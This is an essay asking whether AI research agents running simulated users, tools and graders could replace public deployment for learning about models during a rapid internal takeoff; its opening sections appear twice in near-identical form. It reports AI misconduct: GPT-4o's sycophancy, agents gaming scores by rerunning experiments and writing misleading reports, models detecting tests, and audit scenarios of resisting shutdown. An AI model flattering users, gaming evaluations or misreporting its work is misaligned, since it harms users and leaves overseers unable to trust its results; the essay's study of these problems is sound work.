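# Whether abundant AI research labour makes synthetic deployment adequate during takeoff

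## What does public deployment teach developers?

Public deployment means releasing an AI model to outside users. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do it mainly to earn money, but they also learn from it, because people use a model in ways its makers did not plan for and complain when it fails. A developer that used its newest models only internally would lose that source of information. Some people argue that it could replace it with synthetic deployment, running a model against simulated users, tools and tasks to learn how it would behave with real ones. The argument matters most for a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress, especially one that happens inside the companies.

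### Why a developer might keep its best models inside

The usual account of a takeoff starts with AI research labour, meaning the research work that AI agents do, such as writing code, designing tests, running experiments and reading transcripts. Agents already do a growing share of this work at the leading companies. If they come to do most of it, each generation of models helps build the next, and better models do better research.

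Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, assumes that an AI's research capability, C, improves at a rate proportional to its current level: dC/dt = kC, where k is a constant. Capability then grows exponentially, C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time. Lermen acknowledges that the equation leaves out bottlenecks. Experiments take time to run, data and chips are finite, and good ideas may get harder to find. But even without feedback from AI's own research capability, Lermen estimates that more chips and better algorithms together already double the effective computing power behind AI about every 3.7 months.

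In an internal-only takeoff, AI systems doing AI research drive rapid progress while only the developer uses the newest models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Limited external deployment falls between internal and public deployment, giving access to a few chosen partners but not the public.

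Some delay before release is normal. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) found that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Even after the announcement, the public had no access to Mythos four months after Anthropic's staff began using it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures blog. Meanwhile, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) observes that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

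Stix and colleagues give two commercial reasons why the delay before release might grow until some models never come out. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a company that could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from using its model than from selling access to it. And if the company that gets furthest ahead wins nearly everything, selling access helps its competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives a small existing example: Google's engineers have a coding assistant that the company keeps for itself.

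Public release also creates a lot of extra work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists the tasks involved: building misuse filters and product interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model to make slides and animated videos, which does nothing for AI research. Patel also expects companies to fear a political backlash if every release visibly replaces another group of workers.

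Safety concerns can also limit public deployment. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Governments can also restrict release, as the United States did in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Restricting release does not make internal use safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

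### What the developer would lose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources of information that are lost when a model is deployed only internally: user reports, analysis by outside researchers, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. The paper focuses on regulators, who can no longer see what the model does. The developer also loses three kinds of information, which I will treat separately because a simulation might replace one and not another.

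## What does public deployment teach developers?

Public deployment means releasing an AI model to outside users. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do it mainly to earn money, but they also learn from it, because people use a model in ways its developers did not plan for and complain when it works badly. A developer that kept its newest models to itself would lose this information. Some people argue that it could replace it through synthetic deployment, which means running a model against simulated users, tools and tasks to learn how it would behave with real ones. The argument matters most for a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress, especially one that happens inside the companies.

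### Why a developer might keep its best models inside

The usual account of a takeoff starts with AI research labour, the research that AI agents do, such as writing code, designing tests, running experiments and reading transcripts. Agents already do a growing share of this work at the leading companies. If they eventually do most of it, each generation of models will help build the next, and better models will do better research.

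Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, models the feedback from AI improving itself by supposing that its research capability, C, grows at a rate proportional to its present level: dC/dt = kC, where k is a constant. Capability then grows exponentially, C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time. Lermen acknowledges that the equation leaves out bottlenecks. Experiments take time, data and chips are finite, and good ideas may get harder to find. But Lermen estimates that even without this feedback, more chips and better algorithms together already double the effective computing power behind AI about every 3.7 months.

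In an internal-only takeoff, AI systems doing AI research drive rapid progress while only the developer uses the newest models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Limited external deployment is an intermediate option in which the developer gives access to a few chosen partners but not to the public.

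Some delay before release is normal. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The announcement did not bring a public release, and the public still had no access four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures blog. Developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

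Stix and colleagues give two commercial reasons why the delay might grow until some models are never released. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a company that could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from using its model than from selling access to it. Second, if the company that gets furthest ahead wins nearly everything, selling the model helps its competitors. As a small example, Google already keeps a coding assistant for its own engineers, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

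Releasing a model also takes a lot of work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists building misuse filters and product interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model to make slides and animated videos, which does nothing for AI research. He also expects companies to fear a political backlash if every release visibly replaces another group of workers.

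Safety concerns can also keep models from public release. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Governments can limit release too, as the United States did in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that withholding a model from the public does not make its internal use safe.

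### What the developer would lose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources of information that disappear when a model is deployed only internally: user reports, analysis by outside researchers, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. The paper focuses on regulators, who can no longer see what the model does. The developer also loses information about failure rates, unforeseen failures and user preferences, and a simulation might replace one of these without replacing the others.

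Public deployment can show developers a model's failure rate, which is how often it makes a mistake they already know to look for, such as inventing a citation. The rate depends on what people actually ask, and rare failures show up only across many conversations. In spring 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would happen about fifty times a week, but a hundred testers could work for a year without seeing it.

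Real use can expose failures that developers did not foresee and so did not test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how a model that could work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen. Its own staff exposed these failures during limited internal use, so a developer that deployed its models only internally during takeoff would still have some real users. But they would be an unrepresentative sample, mostly engineers with engineering problems, and few would ask the model for help with a custody dispute or a failing business.

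Public deployment gives developers a preference signal, which is evidence of what people want that can guide training. Much of a chatbot's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Reactions from real users can inform the scoring rule. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks developers have no substitute for this signal, because people reveal their preferences through what they do, and the data does not exist until somebody deploys a product and watches how people use it. Reed therefore doubts that a datacentre cut off from the economy could become good at much beyond coding and AI research.

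Public deployment has benefits beyond what it teaches developers, such as showing voters and governments what AI can do. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives these considerable weight. No simulation inside a company could provide them, and the case for synthetic deployment concerns only what the developer learns.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

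Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Expert testers on the staff also chatted with the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive user feedback and decided to launch.

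The public quickly noticed the model's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, described "absurd, unearned praise" and a model that called its users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

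OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is good evidence for public deployment, but it has limits. The A/B test involved real people and still favoured the launch, because thumbs ratings and usage figures didn't measure sycophancy. The ratings that helped cause the problem also came from real people, so genuine preferences can mislead developers. The failure was also foreseeable. OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy, and the person in the Bloomberg case was playing a part, which a machine could have done. OpenAI lacked a way to measure the problem and was unwilling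 to hold back a launch on a hunch. It has since said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which would let it track the rate of a failure its earlier tests missed.

### One simulated conversation, from start to finish

To catch the problem with a synthetic deployment, OpenAI would have needed a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. It might have given this model the profile of a line cook who wants to quit his job, open a food truck and hear that this is a wonderful idea. A role-play simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as the cook, while a fine-tuned simulator is a model trained on what real users wrote. In both cases, the simulated user writes the opening message.

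The message goes to the model under test, the new version whose behaviour the developer wants to study. That model tries to open a spreadsheet to check the cook's savings before answering. The spreadsheet doesn't exist, so the request goes to a tool simulator, a model that makes up the replies that files, websites or programs would have given. It returns a few plausible rows showing $6,000 in the bank. Given these figures, the model under test replies that the cook's plan is brave and inspired. The simulated user answers that he will hand in his notice tomorrow. The model under test encourages him, and the conversation ends after a few more turns.

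The transcript then goes to a grader, another model that labels whether a response shows a given failure. Using a written description of sycophancy, it flags both replies. The developer repeats this with thousands of other profiles and estimates the failure rate from the number of flags.

An automated audit is more open-ended. An AI agent gets a broad instruction, such as to find out whether the model being tested encourages rash decisions. It then invents situations that might draw out bad behaviour, and changes its approach when one leads nowhere. Another model judges the result.

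The simulated cook may explain himself better than real cooks do, the invented spreadsheet may be tidier than a real one, and the grader can flag only the problems somebody thought to describe. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Lermen cites an Anthropic measurement on Mythos Preview in which probes of the model's internal activity detected such awareness in 29% of test transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

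The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulation shows and what happens with real people and systems. The standard remedy is calibration, which means checking the simulation's output against real observations and correcting it. This requires fresh real observations, which an internal-only takeoff makes scarce.

Companies already test AI agents on simulated users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs simulated customers against its customer-service agents before any real customer meets them. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads those calls. But Nubank fakes every tool that would change something, so the simulations don't test delays, side effects or the behaviour of the bank's back-end systems. Nubank still bases its deployment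 decisions on results with live customers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a hybrid method that replays real past conversations to the new model instead of simulating the user.

### Adequate for what, and compared with what?

Whether synthetic deployment is adequate depends on what it is used for. To estimate failure rates, a simulation must give figures close enough to the real ones that the developer would make the same decision about launching. To find unforeseen failures, it must turn up most of the serious problems that users would have reported. To provide a preference signal, it must produce reactions that move the model in the same direction during training as real ones would. A simulation that is good at one of these jobs may not be good at the others.

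The adequacy of synthetic deployment depends just as much on how much public use it has to match. Matching a small A/B test is a low bar, as OpenAI's weekend in April 2025 showed, while matching a release to hundreds of millions of people is far harder. Patel's essay suggests a benchmark for a takeoff, proposing that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* includes the guess that limited release to outside partners misses most of the benefit of public release, which would make it a poor substitute.

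A company in an internal-only takeoff would still receive complaints from staff using the newest model and from the public using older ones. The fair comparison is therefore between about 90 days of public use of the newest model and a combination of synthetic deployment, staff use and public reports about older models. The usefulness of those reports depends on the speed of the takeoff. Patel expects the same delay in months to mean an increasingly large difference in ability as progress speeds up, and the company may learn little about its newest model from a complaint about a much weaker one.

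## Why might abundant AI research labour be enough?

Staff time limits how much a developer can learn from synthetic deployment. In the food-truck example, somebody has to think of the line cook, write the grader's description of sycophancy, check that the grader applies it sensibly, and decide what to do about the flagged replies. A company with a few hundred researchers will do this for the problems it already worries about and perhaps not much else. The hope is that AI agents could take over nearly all of this work, and that a company with enough of them could learn from simulations what it would otherwise learn from 90 days of public use.

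Nobody prominent seems to have defended that claim in full. The closest thing is a critic's description: *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions unnamed people who assume that capable systems will get round most bottlenecks through internal deployment and faster research. The researchers who write about automated testing hold parts of the claim, and at least one of them wants to keep monitoring models after release. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction. It has five premises:

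1. AI agents can write scenarios, play users, run audits and read transcripts while taking up little human time.
2. They can produce more conversations than the public does.
3. Simulations can cover rare, hostile and future situations without harming anyone.
4. The same labour can improve the simulator.
5. A simulated user can expose a failure without matching a real person exactly.

If all five premises hold, a company could find most serious failures without public users. They help much less with the preference signal, because a company could get that only from a simulator that likes and dislikes the same things as real people.

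### Who holds which part

Much of the optimism about audits comes from Anthropic. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), though a "very imperfect" one. Anthropic's audits include scenarios such as a shopping assistant for the dark web and a model that will be shut down unless people come to harm. Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes harmful actions in pursuit of a goal, to essentially zero.

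Leike also thinks an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at this research as people are, is in sight. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running its audits and doing most of the transcript reading. But Leike doesn't suggest that audits could replace users, and cites users' impressions as one reason to believe the audits' results. A company in an internal-only takeoff would lose that cross-check on its newest model. Leike describes alignment today as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do.

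*AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, as in Lermen's equation. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI improves people's ability to build the next system safely, judge its risks and hold back when necessary. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. In Lermen's terms, one could ask whether testing improves at a rate of at least k.

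Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to help enormously with safety but not yet able to overpower humanity, though he doubts it would last long. If safety work has to wait for slow, scarce humans while capability work does not, the humans run out of time. A developer in a fast takeoff would therefore need automated testing, but that testing could still be inadequate. In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that experiments can check, and lists some mundane reasons it might still fail, such as too little data, too little time, or nobody doing the tedious work of setting the agents up.

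Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, proposes relying mainly on audits. A developer would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once, including tools that inspect the model's internal activity. If an audit found a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. A model that passed would be used inside and outside the company under monitoring, and the developer might have to start over if that monitoring found a problem. Bowman thinks no single method would be reliable, but that half a dozen good ones would catch dangerous misalignment in any plausible early system of human-expert ability. The optimists can point out that monitoring after release is only the second line of defence here, though Bowman still includes it.

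The plan also depends on the checks being largely independent, and AI labour might undermine that. A reader replying to Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas one model or a few closely related ones would make the same mistakes everywhere. If Claude invents the line cook, plays him, answers him and grades the answer, a single blind spot could go unnoticed through all four steps.

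Repeated auditing and retraining is a further worry, because each round slightly favours models that happen to slip past the audits. Bowman guesses that a developer with excellent versions of every method might run thousands of rounds without much damage, while an unlucky one with only two or three methods could fail after a handful. Abundant labour makes rounds easier to run, so a company in a takeoff would run many more of them.

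### What AI research labour does today

Agents at the leading companies already do much of the work that the argument requires. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

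The companies' own figures are more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote it, though it adds that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent doing post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This seems to conflict with AISI's account, but both could be true if the few decisions left to people are the big ones.

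The best outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis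 of bottlenecks too.

METR measured how fast models gain abilities, mostly on tasks with clear answers, not whether AI labour speeds up the search for bad behaviour. A study from August 2026 comes closer to answering that question.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix. The failures included sycophancy, deception, invented claims and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. For each failure, the agents worked on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

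Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that all five could read. Monitoring models read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger AI.

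The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark b, a standard test for the failure, it was

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b).

If the small model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, and a perfect score was 1, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

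The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, as measured by benchmarks the agents never saw. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, under automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial conversations. But the results didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The difference in cost is harder to discount. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour for its own reasoning,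 while a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

The fixes were partial, and in side experiments on sycophancy the complete set-up closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the paper reports came from the cheating attempts.

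In an experiment that looks more like a takeoff, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on that same audit, which is the selection pressure that worries Bowman, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

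All this is good evidence that agents can do the routine work of testing and repair with little human time, once people have set up the task. In the main experiments, people chose the failures and checked that the benchmarks measured them properly.

### What "well-characterized" leaves out

A failure is well characterised if somebody has noticed it, described it and built a test for it, but the test may cover only part of it. The study defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The line cook with $6,000 in the bank falls outside that definition because he hasn't stated a false belief; he has a bad plan and wants praise for it. The version of the study on Anthropic's blog drops the qualifier from its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which makes the claim bolder.

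Chen and colleagues acknowledge the larger omission. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anybody to build one, so agents have nothing to optimise against. Other failures might appear only when an agent works for days, so a researcher would need many long runs to see them. Carlsmith's safety loop would fall behind if, as Chen and colleagues worry, these problems made alignment improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

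Two suggested tools could help. One is a model that forecasts the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. The other is a system that builds a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Both depend on someone having already found failures, and users have been one source of these. In an internal-only takeoff, the forecaster would have to learn from failures found by staff and audits, which might differ from those users would find.

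### A test of invention

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder task. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization.

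Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the human method, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. So the agents had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

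Both write-ups were misleading. The agents had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, the trick Chen and colleagues caught most often. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch's staff had to check every result by hand, and Owen and Bye note that this reduces the value of using AI for research.

The two studies are fairly compatible. Chen and colleagues gave their agents small models with plenty of room for improvement, quick experiments and many known remedies in the literature, while Epoch's agents had to beat a method that already worked well. Writing customer profiles and reading transcripts is closer to the first kind of work, so Epoch's result only slightly weakens the premise that agents can run simulations cheaply. The misleading write-ups weaken it more, because the developer of an internal-only model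 would rely on agents' reports about conversations that no human had read. Models are also improving quickly, and Owen and Bye say that recent ones do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

### More conversations, and stranger ones

A company may not need to match the volume of ChatGPT's public traffic, because most public conversations are routine and the developer learns little from them. Agents can aim simulated conversations at situations where a model seems likely to fail, and a grader can read every transcript. Simulations are also quick. If progress doubles in pace, a model falls as far behind in 90 days as it used to in 180, while a batch of simulated conversations might take an afternoon.

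Cost then matters, and variety probably matters more. Results from the study of automated researchers are somewhat discouraging about variety. In that study, 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, and the diversity of ideas fell slightly over a run as the scores rose. A thousand agents might likewise all write versions of the same customer. But Chen and colleagues could push their agents towards novelty by rejecting unoriginal proposals. On sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for human ideas. It would help to know whether this also works on simulated users, and whether the unusual ones reveal failures that the ordinary ones miss.

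Simulation may have its clearest advantage with dangerous situations. An agent can play a suicidal teenager or a patient fraudster a million times without anyone getting hurt, whereas public deployment reveals the worst failures by letting them happen to real people. Agents can also simulate events that have not happened yet and so don't appear in today's public traffic, such as a model in charge of a whole laboratory learning that its developers plan to replace it.

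All of this is useful only if a model behaves the same way in staged situations as in real ones, and evaluation awareness could prevent that. But Leike's best guess is that awareness explains only a small part of the measured progress, at least for Anthropic's models. Anthropic found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and after the company removed it, the model was both less aware and less misaligned. Similar tests on stronger models would show whether awareness still explains so little.

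### Improving the simulator

If simulated users are unrealistic, a company with abundant labour can put some of it to work on the simulator. Agents could compare simulated messages with fresh ones from the public users of older models, and adjust the simulator until a grader could no longer tell them apart. This would give the agents a metric to optimise, which Chen and colleagues showed they are good at doing. Better models would also simulate users more realistically. This process applies Carlsmith's safety loop to testing, and it is the part of the argument that could make simulations good enough to stand in for people's preferences.

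A simulator's score could rise without the simulator getting better at its job. In the August study, agents that optimised a single benchmark got results that didn't generalise, and a simulator could likewise learn to imitate real users' spelling without learning what makes them angry. People also ask different things of a stronger model, so messages to the old one may be a poor guide. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra raises a similar question about how well training on games, simulated environments and internal deployment carries over to messy tasks like booking flights. A useful experiment would be to tune a simulator on the users of an older model, predict how people will treat its successor, and then release the successor to check the predictions.

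### Imperfect users can still find failures

Software testers have long fed programs random input that no customer would type, because it can expose bugs that customers would later hit. The same reasoning applies to simulated users. Even if the line cook is unrealistic, one conversation in which the model calls his plan inspired is enough for the developer to see the failure and start to fix it. This works only for finding failures, not for estimating how often they happen or learning what people prefer.

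The strongest support comes from Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, which reports that Anthropic had at the time seen essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. If that is still true, users have mostly been finding problems that a more diligent developer would have found without them. But it is easier to say afterwards that a test could have caught a problem than to run that test beforehand, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

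More agents would run more tests, but those tests might not find the serious problems that users would. To check, a developer could let its agents audit a model without a time limit, seal the list of failures they found, release the model, and count how many of the serious problems users reported were on the list.

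## Why might a simulation be limited by its model of people?

However long AI agents spend auditing a model, the people they simulate are based on what the simulator learned in training. A simulator playing a line cook, for example, draws on whatever its training data contained about cooks, money and people who want encouragement. The simulated cook's reactions can therefore tell the developer about real cooks only as far as the simulator has learned what they are like. In an internal-only takeoff, the model being tested keeps changing, and so does what real cooks would ask of it, but no new data from the public arrives to update the simulator. Critics conclude that any errors in how it represents people will persist, and that the simulated conversations won't reveal them.

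### The data processing inequality

The claim about inference rests on a theorem. According to the data processing inequality, no computation on a set of data can increase the information it carries about its source. Let P be how people behave, D the training data they left behind, S the simulator trained on those data, and C the simulated conversations. They form a chain,

P → D → S → C,

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The mutual information I(P; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about P on average. The inequality is

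I(P; C) ≤ I(P; S) ≤ I(P; D).

The proof is short. The information that D and S jointly carry about P can be split in two ways:

I(P; D) + I(P; S | D) = I(P; S) + I(P; D | S).

The term I(P; S | D) is the information about people that the simulator gives someone who already has the training data. It is zero because the simulator's only contact with people was through that data. So I(P; S) equals I(P; D) minus a non-negative quantity. The same argument applies to the step from S to C.

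The limit set by a simulation's model of people is the same for one transcript and for a billion. For example, politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that language models answered as though it explained up to 67%. Polling ten times as many simulated people would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

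The inequality doesn't quantify the ceiling, which could be very high, and it limits only what the conversations reveal about people. Because the model under test takes part in every conversation, the developer can still learn a lot about it, such as whether its tool calls fail and whether it flatters the cook. A failure rate depends on both the model and its users, so a simulation can represent the model accurately and still give the wrong rate.

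Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same theorem to models that train on their own output. Without outside signals, each round can only preserve or lose information about the task. With an outside signal E, such as fresh human data or whether a program runs or crashes, the limit rises to I(P; D) + I(P; E | D). They also repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts. The responses it judged never changed, but it accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual critiques still looked plausible, so nobody inside the loop would have noticed the change.

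Li and colleagues recommend keeping the judge fixed. That would stop the judge from drifting, but if it learned about people from the same data as the simulator, it would keep the errors it started with.

### People change when the models do

The argument so far assumes that what people ask of AI stays the same. Herbie Bradley, whose tweets set out an earlier version of the critics' case, suggests that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift in response to AI. For example, someone who discovers that a model can keep a shop's books for a month may start giving it the accounts instead of asking it to proofread emails.

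The developer then has data about how people treated the old model and wants to know how they will treat the new one. The inequality still holds, but the old data may carry less information about how people will treat the new model. How much less is an empirical question. People's worries about money and health probably change slowly, while the tasks they trust a model with could change within months.

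### Reed's case against the isolated datacentre

Reed's doubts about an isolated datacentre, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, are mostly about capability, and the essay warns readers about its "bombastic claims".

Reed thinks models become good at what they get to practise, and that for most tasks the training data contain descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Without such records, learning more from each example doesn't help. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. Claude writes good strategy advice for the board game Dominion but, according to Reed, isn't great at playing it.

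Reed's more conventional objection to simulating the practice is that isolated AI researchers couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task without a true measure of success. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. If graders can mislead in coding, Claude 8 is unlikely to learn from a test called Become-POTUS whether it has made Claude 9 better at winning the presidency. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to seem to approach superintelligence when it is only learning to pass tests.

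In synthetic deployment, this problem affects the grader, and it is worse for some purposes than for others. Failure is often easier to recognise than success. A grader doesn't need to know how to run a food truck to see that a cook with $6,000 in the bank shouldn't hear only that his plan to open one is inspired. But only the next few years of his life could show whether more cautious advice would have served him better.

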